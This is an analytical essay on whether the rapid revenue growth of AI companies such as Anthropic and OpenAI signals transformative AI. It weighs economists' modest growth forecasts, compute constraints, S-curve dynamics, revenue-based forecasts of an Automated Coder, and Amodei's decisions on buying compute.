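Many economists doubt that even very capable AI would transform the economy quickly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public to predict the American economy under several scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It performs better than all freelance software engineers, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI provides it as cheaply and reliably as humans do today.

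Assuming all this, the median economist predicted annual growth of 3.5% in 2050, only one percentage point more than without the assumption. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* puts the AI experts' median at 5.3%, still far from explosive growth. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, the economists cited the decades that electrification and computers took to raise productivity, shortages of chips and power, and an ageing population. They were also very unsure, with 80% intervals of 1% to 7% for growth in the rapid scenario.

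Schubert suspects that the respondents did not fully take in the scenario. He also thinks they have not thought much about AI and growth, and so are not experts on it in the way that climate scientists are experts on warming. The first suspicion is plausible. The researchers did tell respondents that adoption could lag behind capability, but a lag is a poor explanation for a forecast about 2050, two decades after the machines arrive. Schubert calls the predicted fall in labor force participation, from about 61% to 55%, slight, but Jacob Peacock replied that the rate has stayed between 58% and 67% since the 1940s.

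More thought might not change many minds. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100. The median estimate was 25% among AI experts and 5% among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of prediction. After the two groups exchanged arguments, the AI experts' median was unchanged and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%. In a follow-up study, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments about AI, and their forecasts did not converge either.

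Schubert's criticism also fails to touch economists who have plainly thought about the question. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI's capabilities. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4-5% as a more reasonable baseline. They accept that a textbook model can produce an explosion, because automation replaces labor with capital and so removes the shortage of workers as a limit on growth. But they argue that this would require five things at once:

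- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on whatever AI has automated.
- Buyers exist for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

The least obvious condition concerns spending. When AI makes something very cheap, people may spend less of their income on it and more on things that still need human attention or scarce materials. Those things would limit overall growth, however good AI becomes at everything else.

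Moll and Imas recommend thinking about future levels before growth rates. They ask how much richer people will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. The same exercise is useful for AI revenue. If the trend of tripling every year continued for six more years, then by 2032 customers would be paying AI companies most of what the entire world produces today.

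Anthropic's own economic scenarios are mostly modest too. They have the American economy growing at 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that the model behind the scenarios leaves out whether anyone could afford to buy the output, which is one of the conditions on Moll and Imas's list.

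Moll has also bet on his view. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless American output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At those odds, MacAskill's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20%, so he and his partners need not think it likely. The deadline falls only a year or two after the dates given by the simple revenue extrapolations.

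Modest economic growth and very high AI revenue could coexist for a while. If a company replaces a $100,000 employee with $100,000 worth of AI that does the same work, AI revenue goes up but the company's output does not. AI revenue could therefore grow a lot by replacing wages, and this shift would change working life well before it affected GDP. But the surveyed economists don't expect much replacement of workers either. In the rapid scenario, they expect AI to cause the loss of about 10 million American jobs by 2050, which at $100,000 a job comes to $1 trillion a year. The extrapolation at 3x a year reaches that amount in 2028.

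## What drives the growth, and whether it can last

AI companies run their models on specialized chips in data centers, and they split this computing power, or compute, between serving customers and developing new models. Revenue is therefore the product of three quantities:

revenue = total compute × share that serves customers × revenue per unit of that share

An AI company can increase its revenue by adding chips, by moving chips from research to serving customers, or by earning more from each chip. It earns more per chip when its models improve or when demand for its existing models exceeds the supply of chips.

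These causes have different implications for transformative AI. Revenue growth is evidence of progress if it comes from improving models, but growth that comes from more firms adopting existing models would continue for a while even if progress stopped. Adding chips raises revenue only if customers want more AI, so growth from added chips shows strong demand but not necessarily better models. Moving chips from research to serving customers raises revenue now but slows development of the next model.

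Advertising could also add a lot of revenue without much progress in AI. Mills reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads that year and $100 billion in 2030, a 2.5x increase each year. The projection assumes 2.75 billion weekly users and a share of a market that Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok dominate. OpenAI might achieve this with models only slightly better than today's.

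### Stacked S-curves

Sales of a new product often follow an S-curve, starting slowly, climbing steeply, and leveling off once most likely buyers have it. You and Bye suggest that AI revenue may be a stack of such curves. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, when its GPT-3 model was a niche product. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised revenue to $1 billion a year during 2023, and growth then slowed to 3x in 2024. The next steep climb began in late 2025, when coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough for serious work and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

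Revenue can jump like this even if the models improve smoothly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin said the best explanation he knew for the success of coding agents was that more data and compute had made mistakes at each step rare enough for agents to finish long tasks. He found no new technique that explained it. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, while one that is right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. A customer might have no use for the first agent and pay a lot for the second. The burst of revenue in early 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI progress sped up.

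You and Bye ask how many more thresholds of this kind lie ahead, such as agents that can undertake large projects and agents that automate white-collar work outside programming. If another threshold comes soon, a new curve could start before the coding curve flattens. If none does, they expect growth to slow from 3x a year to 2x, then to 50%, and eventually to the 20-30% of mature technology giants.

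In *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) are optimistic about further growth. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of the AI industry. They argue that most office work consists of reading, thinking, writing and checking, as programming does, so agents threaten information work worth $15 trillion a year. They also see plenty of room for growth in programming, since 84% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI but only 31% used coding agents.

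The weak point in this argument is that programs are easier to check than much other office work. Wiblin notes that a computer can often test whether a program works, so AI companies can let a model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that succeed. Nobody can test a legal strategy or a reorganization plan that way. The companies had also concentrated on coding. AI may well succeed at other office work, but its quick success at programming is a poor guide to how long that will take.

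Use of existing models can also grow. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, believes most organizations barely use what AI can already do (Estrada, 2026, *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*). OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. Some of that increase could come from better models released in the meantime. But if much of it comes from habit, OpenAI's revenue can keep rising for some time even if models don't cross a new capability threshold.

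### The limit on compute

Larsen's argument that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028 depends on Anthropic's revenue continuing to grow tenfold a year. One commenter replied that Anthropic's compute would only roughly triple in 2027. Revenue per unit of compute would then have to more than triple that year, and do so again in 2028. Anthropic had grown in large part by using a bigger share of its chips to serve customers, and that share can't keep rising forever.

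Anthropic then tripled its run rate in a single quarter. If its compute was growing 3x a year, it grew only about 32% that quarter, so revenue per unit of total compute must have more than doubled in three months. When someone pointed this out, the commenter admitted surprise but stood by the argument. That seems fair, since revenue per unit of compute did rise steeply, as the commenter had argued it would have to.

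Part of the rise comes from higher gross margins, the share of revenue left after paying the direct cost of serving customers. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. At 38%, a company takes in $1.61 for every dollar it spends serving customers, and at 70% it takes in $3.33, about twice as much. Compute also became more expensive. The rental price of the H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, although the price of a given amount of compute had been falling by about 30% a year.

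*Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a post on Patel's website, considers what would have to happen for Anthropic to reach $1 trillion in revenue by the end of 2027 on three times the compute. The company could use a larger share of its compute to serve customers, but OpenAI's share has already gone from about a quarter in 2024 to perhaps half, so it can at most double again. If that share stayed the same, margins would have to rise from about 80% to about 94%, and rivals would probably undercut prices that high.

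The remaining possibility is that compute becomes far more valuable. The post estimates that if an AI running on one H100 could do a human software engineer's job, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times its present price. Revenue could then grow tenfold on triple the compute, but only because AI had become good enough to replace engineers. Revenue that grows much faster than compute is therefore better evidence of improving models than revenue growth alone, though it isn't conclusive, because a chip shortage also lets companies charge more for existing models.

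OpenAI's compute and revenue, by contrast, both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives the company's compute as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, with year-end revenue run rates of $2 billion, $6 billion and over $20 billion. The run rate therefore stayed at about $10 billion per gigawatt. Newer chips do more calculations per gigawatt, so OpenAI's revenue per calculation probably fell.

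Friar concludes that more compute would have brought faster growth. Her figures fit that claim, but they would look the same if revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, so they don't show that ten times the compute would have brought ten times the revenue. OpenAI also cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% in July 2026, so customers must use five times as much of it to bring in the same revenue.

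Even growth of 3x a year may soon require higher revenue per unit of compute. The post on Patel's website breaks the yearly tripling of compute into three factors:

- Better chips contribute 1.4x.
- New chip factories contribute 1.2x, and a shortage of the machines that print chips will hold this down until at least 2030.
- AI contributes 1.8x by taking over production capacity that used to make chips for other devices.

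AI chips can't keep taking production capacity from other devices for long. By the end of 2027, they will take up 86% of one of the most advanced production lines. Without capacity taken from other devices, compute would grow only about 1.7x a year. For revenue to triple each year, revenue per unit of compute would then have to grow 1.8x a year. For revenue to grow tenfold, it would have to grow 6x.

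### Predicting the Automated Coder from revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a model that ties revenue to capability instead of extending it over time. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that merges many benchmarks into one score. So far, the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If R₀ is revenue at today's score E₀, revenue at a score of E is

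R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀) / 15)

The forecasters then guess the leading company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder, meaning coding AI that the company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The formula converts that revenue into an ECI score, and a separate forecast of AI progress gives the date when AI will reach that score. Because the date depends on capability, it moves later if data center construction slows and earlier if AI speeds up its own development.

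ECI was rising about 15 points a year, so the historical fit implies tenfold annual revenue growth. The forecasters expected growth to slow and estimated the current rate at 5-7x a year. They acknowledge that the formula leaves out changes in margins and in the share of compute that serves customers, both of which helped Anthropic grow, and that revenue might not be exponential in ECI even if both stayed constant. They allowed for these problems by judgment when choosing their numbers. Their estimate already looks slightly high, since Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized 4.6x in the third quarter.

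The forecast also depends heavily on a guess about how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, which nobody knows. If revenue grows 5-7x a year, raising that guess tenfold moves the forecast date 14 to 17 months later.

The forecasters therefore give more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three, estimates it at 2x today and assumes that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20x, the level he associates with an Automated Coder. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If the right target were 32x, as their full model suggests, reaching it would take only three or four months longer.

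This method depends on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound is 1.04x, while Anthropic's staff estimated 4x in an internal survey. With his other numbers unchanged, the Automated Coder is 44 months away if uplift is 1.04x today and 13 months away if it is 4x. Revenue is much easier to measure, but it is harder to say how much revenue would correspond to the milestone.

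Their third method uses the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and all three methods give similar dates. This agreement should add only a little confidence. Kokotajlo says it makes him somewhat more confident, because he chose his numbers before seeing the results. But the forecasters concede that they may have subconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed what they already believed, and one of them, Eli Lifland, had seen results from a simplified uplift model before setting his. The methods also share a single forecast of how fast AI will improve, and differ only in how much improvement they require. If that forecast is too fast, all three dates will be too early but still similar.

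The forecasters don't fully trust the model either. Brendan Halstead lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly to allow for unknown problems. Their dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

### How other companies slowed down

People who doubted that Anthropic's growth was unprecedented have pointed to Zoom, Moderna and Nvidia. During the pandemic, Zoom doubled its revenue in a quarter at a run rate above $1 billion, and Moderna more than doubled its own from a run rate of about $7 billion, also in a quarter, but growth at both companies then slowed abruptly. Nvidia's revenue has kept doubling every year since it passed $100 billion, but Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so its growth is part of the same boom.

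The pandemic gave Zoom and Moderna a sudden rush of customers, whereas Anthropic grew by improving its products. Its growth could still prove temporary if it came from a one-time rush, with programmers everywhere adopting coding agents within a few months. Moderna had not passed $40 billion in annual revenue when The Decoder reported Epoch AI's comparison of fast-growing companies. Google took a decade to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue, and Anthropic has nearly done the same in one year.

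A more general rule comes from the newsletter Exponential View, which Josh You quoted in the comments on Schubert's essay. In data from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies with revenue above $50 million, growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI together started from August's $105 billion and were growing 3x a year, a growth rate of 200%. If the rate fell by a third with each doubling, it would be 133% after one doubling, 89% after two and 59% after three.

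| Growth from $105 billion, starting at 3x a year | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3x | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Falls by a third with each doubling | 2.9 | 11.5 |
| Falls by half with each doubling | 4.1 | 37 |

Revenue reaches $1 trillion by about 2030 in every row. Revenue of $10 trillion would be much better evidence of AGI, but the dates for reaching it range from 2030 to 2063.

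The two companies' growth in 2025 exceeded what this rule predicts. Their combined run rate grew 3.1x in 2024, so even the milder version would have predicted growth of about 2x in 2025, but it grew 4.7x. In the third quarter of 2026, their annualized growth fell from 9.4x to 4.8x while revenue rose by less than half, a steeper fall than the harsher version predicts. A single quarter is too little evidence to show that the rule now applies.

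OpenAI also forecasts slower growth. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, reported a projection that implies growth of 1.7x or 1.8x a year from the end of 2025. But companies have reasons to give investors targets they can beat, and OpenAI has since grown faster than it projected.

### Who has to explain the trend

Bouchard rejected Schubert's view that the sceptics bear the burden of proof. He said that extending a trend without a causal explanation "is not empiricism! It is mysticism!" and compared it to buying a share because its price has been going up. The comparison is poor because traders bid up a share as soon as they expect it to rise, so past price rises are little help in predicting future ones. Revenue has more momentum, because customers who find a tool useful this month will usually pay for it again next month.

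Revenue growth also has at least a partial causal explanation, which You and Bye call the compute feedback loop. Better models earn more from each chip, the revenue pays for more chips, and companies use those chips to train better models. The loop gives a reason to expect growth to continue, but it also suggests that growth could end if chip production fell behind or a better model failed to open a new market.

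You's reply to Bouchard relied more on the record of past growth than on its causes. He said in May that Anthropic's 80-fold pace would end within months, and it did. He also thought it safe to forecast that Anthropic would still be more than doubling every year once it was as large as the biggest technology companies. That would break the ICONIQ pattern, but Nvidia has done something similar.

Who has the burden of proof depends on how far ahead one looks. For the next year or two, Schubert is right that it falls on anyone who predicts a collapse in growth, because AI companies have so much momentum. For growth from $100 billion to $10 trillion in revenue, it falls more heavily on those who expect the trend to continue. No company has ever done this, and existing chip factories could not support it unless each chip generated far more revenue than it does now.

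### Amodei's trillion-dollar decision

Amodei has had to decide how much of Anthropic's money to commit on the assumption that the trend will continue. Data centers take a year or two to build, so the company must order compute long before it knows what customers will spend. He explained the calculation to Patel in February 2026. If revenue started at $10 billion and grew tenfold a year for two more years, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore order $1 trillion a year of compute starting then, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year, Anthropic would take in $250 billion and owe $1 trillion.

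Amodei chose to buy enough compute to support revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Patel objected that this looked like the choice of someone who thought powerful AI was a long way off. Patel said he would gladly spend $5 trillion to run a real country of geniuses, because if established companies didn't want to hire them, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI.

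Amodei answered that the main uncertainty was diffusion. An AI might invent a cure, but somebody still has to test the drug, get it approved and manufacture it. Even COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone. He also doubted that spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring much more benefit than spending $300 billion, and said a competitor that bought the larger amount might go bankrupt first.

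Amodei gives even odds that powerful AI will arrive within one to three years. A delay of a year or more is therefore quite likely, and it would be fatal to a company that had bet everything on an early date. Those odds justify caution, so Patel's objection doesn't show that Amodei privately expects a long wait. But Amodei's explanation is incomplete, because he is uncertain about the technology itself as well as its diffusion. When Patel pressed him, he asked what would happen if the country of geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. Patel's point about starting companies also has some merit, since geniuses who could do that would not have to wait for a cautious customer's legal department.

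OpenAI has taken a larger risk. According to PitchBook's *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026), it has $1.15 trillion in infrastructure obligations, which stay fixed whatever happens to its revenue. PitchBook considers this mismatch manageable while growth accelerates but a threat to the company's survival if it doesn't.

Amodei's caution left Anthropic short of compute when demand surged in 2026, but it looks wise for 2027. If Anthropic ends 2026 with a run rate of $100 billion and then grows at its third-quarter pace, its run rate at the end of 2027 will be about $460 billion, less than half of what the trillion-dollar order would have cost.
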